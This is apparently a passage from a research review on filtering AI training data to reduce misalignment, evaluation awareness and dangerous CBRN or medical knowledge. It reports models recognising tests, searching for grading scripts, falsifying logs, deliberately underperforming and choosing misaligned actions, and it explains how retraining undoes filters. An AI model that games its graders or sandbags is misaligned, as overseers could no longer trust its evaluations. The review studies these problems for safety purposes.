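Millidge offered no experiment to support the low estimate of the cost. Tice, Radmard and colleagues later ran a controlled experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), though they were mainly studying self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

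The filter was a blocklist. It removed any document that contained a distinctive term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "RLHF" (a common method of post-training), or that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a word such as "kills", "deceives" or "dangerous". The researchers designed the list to catch all 230 hand-labelled examples of misbehaving AI and similar beings while removing less than 10% of the data.

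The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the data for midtraining, a final stage of pretraining that uses higher-quality text. It was so broad that it removed a news report that mentioned a robot for finding land mines and a podcast excerpt that mostly advertised a course on professional networking. The researchers replaced the missing text by repeating documents that had passed the filter, so the filtered model was trained on as much text as the unfiltered one, but with less variety.

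The researchers tested the models with 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered two actions. In one, an AI designing its own successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety, using articles, blog posts and interviews for 2,671 of them and textbooks for the other 1,503. Each model answered every question in eight formats, with the two options in both orders.

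The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% |

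Filtering clearly changed the models' answers, but the size of the change is harder to interpret. Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% does not show much of a preference either way. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose options by their position. Every question appeared in both orders, so this tendency pulls the score towards 50% and could explain part of the gap.

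Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. The added documents made up about 1% of the training data and were written as research papers, news articles, stories and other formats. They often described an AI that considers a harmful action, rejects it and explains why. By contrast, the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about how an AI should behave when the stakes are high.

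The researchers generated an average of about 2,800 of these documents from each article question, so the 9% partly reflects training on very similar situations. They generated none from the textbook questions, and the score on those was even lower. The content still had to be close to the subject of the test. Rewriting classic novels to include a kind and loyal AI companion worked much less well.

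### Results after post-training

The filter's benefit shrank after the researchers gave all the models the same post-training. The next table shows results on the article questions for models with no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) and for models told they were a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". The last column shows the average score, from 0 to 1, on seven tests of general ability.

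| Training data | Misaligned choices, no system prompt | Misaligned choices, "helpful, honest, and harmless" | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 34.9% | 33.5% | 0.49 |
| Filtered | 30.8% | 27.7% | 0.48 |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI | 26.9% | 20.9% | 0.46 |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 13.2% | 9.3% | 0.45 |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 15.6% | 7.3% | 0.47 |

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models fell from 14 percentage points to 4 with no system prompt and 6 with the longer system prompt. It was almost 10 points when the system prompt was just "You are an AI assistant." Adding this sentence raised the unfiltered model's misaligned choices from 34.9% to 41.0%, but barely affected the filtered model, which went from 30.8% to 31.4%. This would be expected if misalignment is self-fulfilling, since the filter had removed most of what the model might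 associate with the word "AI".

Another result fits the hypothesis less well. The model trained throughout on extra documents about misaligned AI ended up better than both the filtered and the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. The timing seems to matter, because models trained on such documents only near the end of pretraining remained worse than the unfiltered model, at about 45%.

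When the training data already included good examples, adding the filter brought no consistent benefit. It made the score slightly worse with no system prompt and slightly better with the longer prompt. Good examples are also more convenient, because a developer can add them to a model that has finished pretraining, whereas a filter has to be in place from the start. Adding them in a short extra stage at the end gave 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from including them throughout.

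The filter lowered average general ability by only 0.01, which supports Millidge's estimate. The largest drop was from 0.33 to 0.28, on a test of how well models handle individual letters in words. Each version of the model was trained only once, so differences this small could be chance. Adding good examples appeared to lower the average more, by 0.02 to 0.04.

None of the seven tests measured knowledge of AI, which is what the filter removed. This loss is the main reason the team does not recommend filtering. In an online discussion, one of the researchers predicted that filtered models would understand AI dramatically less well, making them less useful for alignment research and worse at advising policymakers and the public about the risks of advanced AI.

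The study also leaves Millidge's main question open, because it measured which actions models chose in described scenarios but did not check whether the filtered model was worse at recognising a test. The models were far too small to carry out a deception, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

The protection was also easy to undo by training on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, which earlier research had found can make a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. When Tice's team tried this, every model they tested became broadly misaligned, including the filtered one. However, further training on harmless programming and multiple-choice questions left the differences between the models mostly intact.

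### Teaching models how evaluations are designed

A different experiment looked directly at knowledge of testing, by adding it instead of taking it away. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues trained three existing models on about 106 million tokens of artificial documents about evaluations. The documents described seven features that tests often have:

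- answers that are easy to verify
- conflicting goals
- ethical dilemmas
- harmful requests
- inconsistencies in the setting
- placeholders where real names or data should be
- unusual levels of access

The documents described these features in general terms and included no test questions. The researchers gave the models several standard safety tests. AgentHarm gives a model harmful tasks to carry out, and Agentic Misalignment puts it in workplace situations where a harmful action would serve its goals. The control versions of Qwen3 and GLM had extra training on random web pages, and the control version of Nemotron on a different set of artificial documents.

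| Model and measure | Original | Trained on evaluation design | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, refusals on AgentHarm | 9.7% | 30.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3, refusals on AgentHarm | 8.0% | 22.7% | 5.1% |
| GLM, refusals on AgentHarm | 50.0% | 43.4% | 44.9% |
| Nemotron, harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | 39.7% | 2.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3, harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | 37.0% | 8.8% | 41.7% |
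| GLM, harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | 18.7% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

Nemotron and Qwen3 scored much safer after training on text about evaluations. GLM refused fewer harmful tasks than before. It also took fewer harmful actions, but that drop was just as large when it was trained on random web pages instead.

The effect usually appeared even in responses that did not mention a test. In those responses, Nemotron's refusals improved on five of six measures and Qwen3's on four, by an average of about 9 percentage points in each case. A developer who searched the models' reasoning for remarks about tests would have missed these improvements.

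Deckenbach and colleagues conclude that knowledge of how tests work may inflate safety scores. But the documents discussed harmful requests and ethical dilemmas at length, so they might instead have made the models more cautious in real use too, and the higher scores would partly reflect that caution. Nemotron did become more cautious with harmless prompts that looked dangerous, refusing 12.2% of them, up from 4.5%.

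One of the tests helps separate these explanations, because its scenarios come in hypothetical and real versions. A model that had learned to spot tests should change most on the hypothetical ones. Nemotron did, with refusals rising from 47.0% to 55.5% on the hypothetical version and only from 68.0% to 68.5% on the real one. Qwen3's refusals rose by exactly 15 points on both, which looks more like general caution.

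The researchers recommend that developers filter documents about evaluation methods out of pretraining data and keep their own test procedures away from models. They compare this to psychology experiments in which participants aren't told what the experiment is testing. Such a filter would be much narrower than the blocklist and leave most knowledge of AI in place. Tice's team also sees a case for selective filtering, such as removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. But Deckenbach's experiment only shows what happens when a model gains this knowledge. Removing it might not have the opposite effect, especially if a model can learn it elsewhere.

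### Awareness that comes from later training

Models seem to become more alert to alignment tests even when their training tasks include none. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, examines part of the training of o3, one of the company's reasoning models. In this stage, before safety training began, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for completing difficult tasks, none of which were alignment tests. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

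The researchers see this as part of a broader habit they call metagaming. In a tabletop game, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the story to decide what a character should do. A model metagames when it reasons about how someone will score or monitor its work, beyond what the task describes. It can do this without knowing whether it is in training, a test or real use, and it may be wrong about what earns a reward.

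Reinforcement learning would encourage a model to think about how it will be graded. When a model has to fix a program and hidden checks decide whether it earns a reward, thinking about what the checks might cover will sometimes earn it a reward it would otherwise have missed. Training then reinforces that reasoning. Hobbhahn describes a version of the model that regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

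Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since in one test metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The incentives in a test mattered more. In another test, the model read that it was being evaluated and that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. Its awareness of the evaluation rose during training, but it did not rise in a version where a low score would stop deployment.

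Reasoning about tests did not reliably make the model behave better. In many of the alignment tests, its rate of misaligned actions stayed about the same or rose. Later safety training also had uneven effects. The table compares the model at the end of this stage of reinforcement learning with the released version of o3.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
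|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid penalties | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the apparent success in the first row meant that the model had stopped thinking about its graders or had only stopped writing about them. In a third test, where the model had to admit that it could not complete a programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

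Other models show a similar pattern. Feng and colleagues examined OLMo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from several stages of post-training. On two safety tests, verbalised awareness was about the same after training on example answers as after training on comparisons between better and worse answers. It was much higher after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

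Reinforcement learning on ability is one source of evaluation awareness, but Hobbhahn attributes most of the awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to its alignment training. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a similar level even though Anthropic had trained it differently. Hobbhahn also reports the closest thing to a direct test of whether filtering training data prevents awareness. Before a short round of alignment training, researchers removed every example in which the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, but awareness still rose during the training.

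That filter acted late in training, after the model had already trained on internet text about AI evaluations. A model never trained on such text might have developed less awareness, or developed it more slowly. o3 may have drawn on this kind of material, since its reasoning used the word "Redwood", apparently after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with alignment or testing.

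But as training went on, the model also increasingly used its own words, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", for whoever or whatever might be checking its work. A filter could have removed an organisation's name, but the training tasks would still have rewarded the model for thinking about its graders.

### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough test would use a model trained only on text written before computers were invented. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. If the texts were dated correctly, none of them could have described a language model or a safety benchmark.

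Some of the dates were wrong. An old book may have a modern introduction, and a library may record the wrong year for a document. The researchers used a filter to detect anachronisms, but the finished model could still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president.

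Modern AI also influenced talkie through post-training. The researchers used material from old etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and cookbooks to teach it to hold a conversation, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After reinforcement learning of this kind, the smaller version began to answer in numbered lists like those on a modern website. A model trained on a modern AI judge's assessments could also learn something about what such judges reward.

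The restriction made Talkie less capable. It did worse on standard tests than an otherwise identical model trained on the modern web, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. Part of the problem was the quality of the scanned text. In a controlled comparison, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Talkie could solve a few programming problems after seeing examples, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

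Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud as saying that the model, talkie, was "basically" unaware of its cutoff date and, as far as the team could tell, not yet smart enough to work it out by introspection. This is an informal observation about one fact, and the researchers did not report a test of situational awareness. Talkie is also much less capable than current models, so a low score on such a test could reflect either ignorance or weak ability.

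Developers cannot get the same effect by simply telling a modern model to behave as if its training data ended earlier. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), this instruction does not reliably remove what the model learned from later text, especially when the later facts are only indirectly related to the question.

Historical models offer a way to check a filter. *A Language Model from 1913* measures how much probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from different years. For models trained on old text, this probability starts to fall around the cutoff date, while for an ordinary modern model it stays flat. Researchers could use the same method with descriptions of AI evaluations. If a filtered model assigned them at least as much probability as an unfiltered model did, the filter would have missed something.

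None of this work settles whether filtering reduces situational awareness in a capable model. A direct experiment would train two strong models on data that differed only in text about AI and its evaluation, put both through the same reinforcement learning, and measure how well each could distinguish tests from real use. This experiment would be expensive. Filtering by date is a poor substitute because the supply of digital text shrinks quickly as the cutoff moves back.

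### Making tests resemble real use

Even a perfect filter would leave the clues in the test itself, because the model has to read the test. As in the falling-apple example, each clue multiplies the odds, in this case the odds that the model is being tested. The multiplier is how much more likely the clue is to appear in a test than in real use.

Suppose one conversation in 100 is a test, and a placeholder such as "Company X" appears in 20% of tests but only 0.2% of real conversations. Seeing the placeholder multiplies the odds of a test by 100, which raises the probability from 1% to about 50%. Another independent clue of the same strength would raise it to about 99%. If the designers used placeholders in only 1% of tests, seeing one would raise the probability only to about 5%.

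A filter on training data is meant to keep a model from learning how tests differ from real use. A realistic test reduces the difference itself, which is stronger protection because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. If tests and real conversations were statistically identical, then by the data processing inequality no model could use their content to tell them apart. This is why the first recommendation from Deckenbach's team is to make evaluations resemble deployment.

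In practice this is difficult and slow. Hobbhahn says that building a good test now includes a separate phase of convincing the model that it isn't being tested. Accurate details do not always help, because models are wrong about some current facts. One test involved a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini, but the model treated o4 and o5 as impossible and GPT-5 as the only possible next model. The researchers had to change the story to fit the model's assumptions. Filtering out text about AI could make this problem worse, since a model with less information about current AI might treat more true details as suspicious.

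Designers also have trouble telling when they have succeeded. If they keep revising a test until the model stops mentioning evaluations, the model may still recognise the test without saying so. Hobbhahn worries that every available method could hide the model's awareness without reducing it.

Another approach is to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Feng and colleagues found 5,000 neurons, or small computing units, linked to verbalised awareness. Holding these neurons at their normal level of activity cut the rate at which models mentioned a test from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. It also weakened an internal signal of unverbalised awareness. But in QwQ-32B, the model they studied most closely, refusals of harmful requests also fell, and about half of that fall occurred because the neurons contribute directly to refusal. A developer who used this method to predict behaviour in real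 use might therefore overestimate how dangerous the model is.

Realism has a further limit, because a safety test has to include some of the clues. Harmful requests, ethical dilemmas and unusual access are on the list of seven features. To find out whether a model would abuse control of a bank's payment system, developers have to give it what looks like control of one, which few real users do. Developers can copy everyday conversations closely, but the situations in which misbehaviour would do the most damage are rare in real use, so tests of them are the hardest to disguise.

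## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Developers filter out text about AI to change how a model behaves, but they also filter training data to limit what a model knows, for example by removing text that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. A paper on how a virus enters human cells could help someone design a drug or a weapon, and a filter that removes the paper withholds it from both uses.

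Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and answers. Someone who has downloaded the model can turn those blocks off and train away its refusals, so any lasting protection has to come from keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Current filters are often much less specific. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, explicit content and personal data from a model's pretraining text, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

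### How a filter works

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data takes five steps:

1. A classifier, usually a small language model, scores each document for how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge.
2. The developer chooses a threshold.
3. The filter removes every document that scores above the threshold.
4. Other text takes the place of what the filter removed, so that the model still trains on the same amount.
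5. The developer trains a new model from scratch on the result.

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous documents but also removes more harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 documents in a collection of a million are dangerous. The invented numbers below compare two thresholds.

| Threshold | Dangerous documents removed | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 200 | 5,000 |
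| Low | 980 | 20 | 80,000 |

Recall is the share of dangerous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are dangerous. The low threshold raises recall from 80% to 98% but lowers precision from about 14% to 1%. Because dangerous documents are rare, even a good classifier removes many more harmless documents than dangerous ones. Most of the harmless documents removed will be on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and microbiology, so the loss falls mainly on people who work in those fields.

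Unlearning, by contrast, starts with a finished model. One widely used method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on text about the unwanted subject towards a random pattern, and is designed to leave its activity on other text unchanged. This takes far less compute than a new training run, and a developer can adjust it if it goes wrong. However, much of the knowledge usually stays in the model.

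### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested filtering at Anthropic. They removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of medium-sized models that differed only in whether their data had been filtered. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons development.

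At the threshold the team selected, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores 25%. Chen and colleagues call the result a 33% relative reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

relative reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filtered model answered about three fewer questions correctly in every hundred. The team gives a margin of 0.4 points on each score. If the two scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the relative reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

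The unfiltered model also knew few of the answers to begin with. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%. The experiment shows that filtering can reduce this knowledge, but not whether it would keep a much more capable model ignorant.

At the same threshold, the filter caused no significant drop in the models' results on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. Results in chemistry and biology fell most when the team filtered too aggressively, as one would expect, since these subjects are close to the dangerous knowledge being removed. Results in mathematics were noisier, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others.

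### Why the best classifier made a worse filter

Chen's team compared several ways of scoring documents, from simple lists of dangerous names to large language models with written instructions about what to flag. They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answered harmless science questions, and a version without its usual refusals answered dangerous ones.

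The best scorer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples came second with 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the researchers used the small model for that and tried adding Claude as a second step.

The small model worked well as a filter on its own. With Claude as a second step, the filter did not reduce the trained model's knowledge of weapons, and the model scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the artificial ones in the classifier test. Claude may also have done better on that test because it had written the documents. The researchers think the definition of harm may be too subtle to convey in instructions, while a model can learn it from examples.

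A developer therefore can't choose a filter by its classification score alone. The only sure test is to train a model on the filtered data, which is the expensive part.

### Deep Ignorance

The most thorough public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning the facts covered by the biology part of WMDP.

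The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the target subjects. A document that contains at least two of these terms goes on to the second stage, where a small classifier estimates the probability that the document covers the target subjects. About 91% of documents never reach the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

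The team mainly compared two filters. The strong filter removed every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it removed only 5%. The team replaced those documents with others that contained blocklisted terms but that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

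Both versions removed a lot of harmless text. On labelled test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98%, but its precision was only 58%, or 44% when the test included ordinary web pages. The classifier's threshold was also so low that a probability of just over 1% was enough to remove a document. The harmless documents removed included an article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the COVID-19 pandemic, a report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying.

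### What the filtered models knew

A model can score higher on WMDP than its knowledge warrants. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, and three language models that saw only the possible answers, without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right this way. They also ran a second version in which the model received only the question, and they checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability.

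The next table shows the results. Guessing would give 25% on both versions of the WMDP test.

| Training data | WMDP, shortcuts removed | WMDP, options hidden | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but they still scored 9 or 10 points above guessing on the multiple-choice version. By Anthropic's measure, the strong filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on that version, and the weak filter removed 50%. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice questions, since a model can often eliminate a bad answer without knowing the right one.

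General ability barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a test in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. Scores on that test also rose by 8 to 10 points when the team gave finished models some practice with multiple-choice questions, so the weak filter's increase probably doesn't mean that filtering makes a model better. The same practice raised WMDP scores by only about 2 points, with or without the filter, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered model's low score.

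The researchers also tried adding false information about the target subjects to the training data. They expected this to suppress the knowledge further, but it often raised the models' WMDP scores. They suspect that even false biology taught the models enough of the vocabulary to exploit weaknesses in the questions.

### How long the ignorance lasts

To test how durable the filtering was, O'Brien's team trained the finished models on papers about the withheld subject. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still scored lower than the unfiltered model had at the start.

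Circuit breaking, the method compared with filtering, is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up. Before any retraining, it was about as effective as filtering, and somewhat better on multiple-choice questions. It failed after a small amount of retraining. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it, but did nothing to restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

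Three hundred million tokens is a small amount, less than a tenth of a percent of what the models had trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of such a run at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a weak barrier and expect the data to be a stronger one. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they cover fairly harmless material. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much of it a model would need.

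In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI distinguishes resistance from robustness. It hopes filtering will be enough against people who have little data, but doesn't expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

A filtered model can use knowledge it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summary but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

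This was an easy case, because each prompt contained exactly the right passage. O'Brien and colleagues think the added danger is limited, because anyone who can find that passage can also read it without a model's help. How limited it is depends on the reader, since a model could explain or apply a passage that a novice wouldn't understand.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using a passage supplied to it. But retraining can remove circuit breaking, and no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied passages.

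A company that keeps control of its model could take advantage of the same weakness by giving approved researchers access to a database of the withheld material, while everyone else uses the model without it.

### Knowledge and habits

Filtering is better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien's team also tested two smaller models from other researchers, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to answer harmful requests, and it was more likely than the unfiltered model to comply when the prompt included examples of an assistant complying.

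O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Rudeness and willingness to obey don't depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick them up from almost anywhere. It may also need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, which would fit the finding by Tice's team that early exposure to documents about misaligned AI left a model better behaved after post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

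### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter wastes text because documents mix subjects. Suppose a 1,000-word article about a hospital's architecture includes 40 words on treating an infection. A filter for medicine must either keep the whole article, letting the model learn from the 40 medical words, or drop it and lose the 960 words about architecture.

Short passages matter because a model can learn from them. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

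In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore scored each token separately. They chose medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve, because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, since "virus" may refer to an infection or a computer program. They tried two ways of handling a medical word. Masking leaves the word in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal replaces the word with a placeholder, so the model never gets it as input.

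They trained models of 521 million parameters with thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all words. Whenever a document filter and a word filter made the models equally bad at predicting medical text, the models trained with the word filter were better at predicting biology text.

The advantage grew with model size. Rathi and Radford found that an ordinary model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about one thirtieth of the computing power when the filter removed whole documents, and less than one seven-thousandth when it removed individual words. The gap widened because larger unfiltered models became much better at medicine, while the filtered ones improved slowly.

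The researchers also gave the largest models exam questions, because predicting medical text is different from practising medicine. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in other subjects. When the filtered models had to write their own answers, they often produced fluent nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

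Filtering out individual words also made refusals easier to train. After training on examples of refusing medical questions, the model whose data had medical words removed refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary questions. The model whose data had medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily learn to refuse questions about unfamiliar subjects. But the filtered models had trouble distinguishing unfamiliar subjects from each other, such as neurology and infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train them to refuse one and discuss the other.

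Labelling errors are the main weakness. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold for removing text can compensate, especially in larger models, which can learn more from the harmless text that remains, but it also made the models somewhat worse at everything. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse at larger sizes, if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

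### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering removes documents but does not counteract what the model learns from those it misses. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also uses the removed documents as negative examples. Glarou and Jaggi, too, chose medicine as their test domain, and they trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters.

The method first removes the most medical documents, which make up 20% of the text, and trains the model on the rest. An ordinary training step makes the next word of a document more probable. After every 50 of these steps, the method takes one step that makes the next word less probable, using the most medical part of the removed text.

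The table gives results for the largest models. The first three columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one, so a negative number means it was better. The last column shows how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting such text. In this experiment, the researchers applied RMU to a model that had already trained on filtered data.

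| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Word filter | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filter and RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Before retraining, RMU appeared to suppress medical knowledge best. After retraining, it had added little to the filter's durability, while DETER lasted about 20 times as long as the filter alone. DETER's advantage grew with model size, from 3 times as long as the filter in the smallest models. A developer who measured only how badly a finished model did on the unwanted subject would have chosen RMU, the less durable method.

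Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model trained on. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the retraining well beyond that point, DETER's lead over word filtering on medical questions disappeared. The method also makes classifier errors more harmful, because the model can be trained against a harmless document that the classifier wrongly selects.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, which may depend partly on learning how such papers are written. O'Brien's team required correct answers to specialist questions. The studies also used models of different sizes and covered different subjects. The number of tokens a filter withstands therefore depends on the particular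 test, and a developer can't apply it to another model.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning varies just as much, though filtering came out ahead in each comparison. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing a document filter took only 1.5 times as much retraining as undoing RMU, an unlearning method, while undoing word removal took 13 times as much.

### Filters in biological models

Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. They can help researchers design drugs, but they might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release these models openly, so filtering has been the preferred safeguard. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of its training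 data. This filtering made the protein model substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

Maiwald's team tested how long such a filter lasts by training versions of ESM-2, an earlier protein model, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models learn by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences. The researchers removed sets of viral proteins from the training data, ranging from only those of viruses that infect humans to all viral proteins and their close relatives.

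The filter weakened the models' predictions for viral proteins, especially in larger models, but had little effect on predictions for other proteins. One test measured how well the models' predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were removed from the training data. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

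The average combines very different results for different viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the largest filtered model's drop in performance at predicting viral sequences. The unfiltered model predicted this family better than any other, so there was more room for performance to fall. Performance on the mutation test barely changed for some other families.

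The protection was also cheap to undo. Training on the withheld proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. The data barrier that O'Brien's team hoped for is mostly absent here because most of the relevant sequences are public.

In one respect, model size favoured filtering more in protein models than in language models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more retraining, as a share of their original training, to recover the filtered knowledge, while Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less. The protein models also didn't readily infer one viral family from others. Withholding only some families mostly reduced their performance on those families. Restricting access to the data on a few dangerous families could therefore be effective, if those data were not already public.

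### What proxy tests can show about danger

None of these experiments measured whether a model could help someone cause harm. WMDP tests knowledge of facts that are related to dangerous work but fairly harmless in themselves. A model could know these facts and still be no help with interpreting images, using software or correcting a failed experiment, which such work might also require. Maiwald and colleagues add that no benchmark yet links a protein model's scores to biological risk.

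A low score is better evidence than a high one, because a model that lacks the background facts will probably do poorly on anything that builds on them. But in *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist came from the same collection of papers as the test questions, so the filter was well suited to removing the answers. It might do worse at removing dangerous knowledge that the collection didn't cover.

Medicine is a different kind of proxy. It fills many documents, which makes knowledge of it easy to measure in small models. Dangerous knowledge is much rarer and might be harder for a filter to recognise. A model might also learn it from only a few documents that the filter missed. The experiments on medicine show how filtering methods compare, but they can't show how much dangerous knowledge would survive in a leading model.

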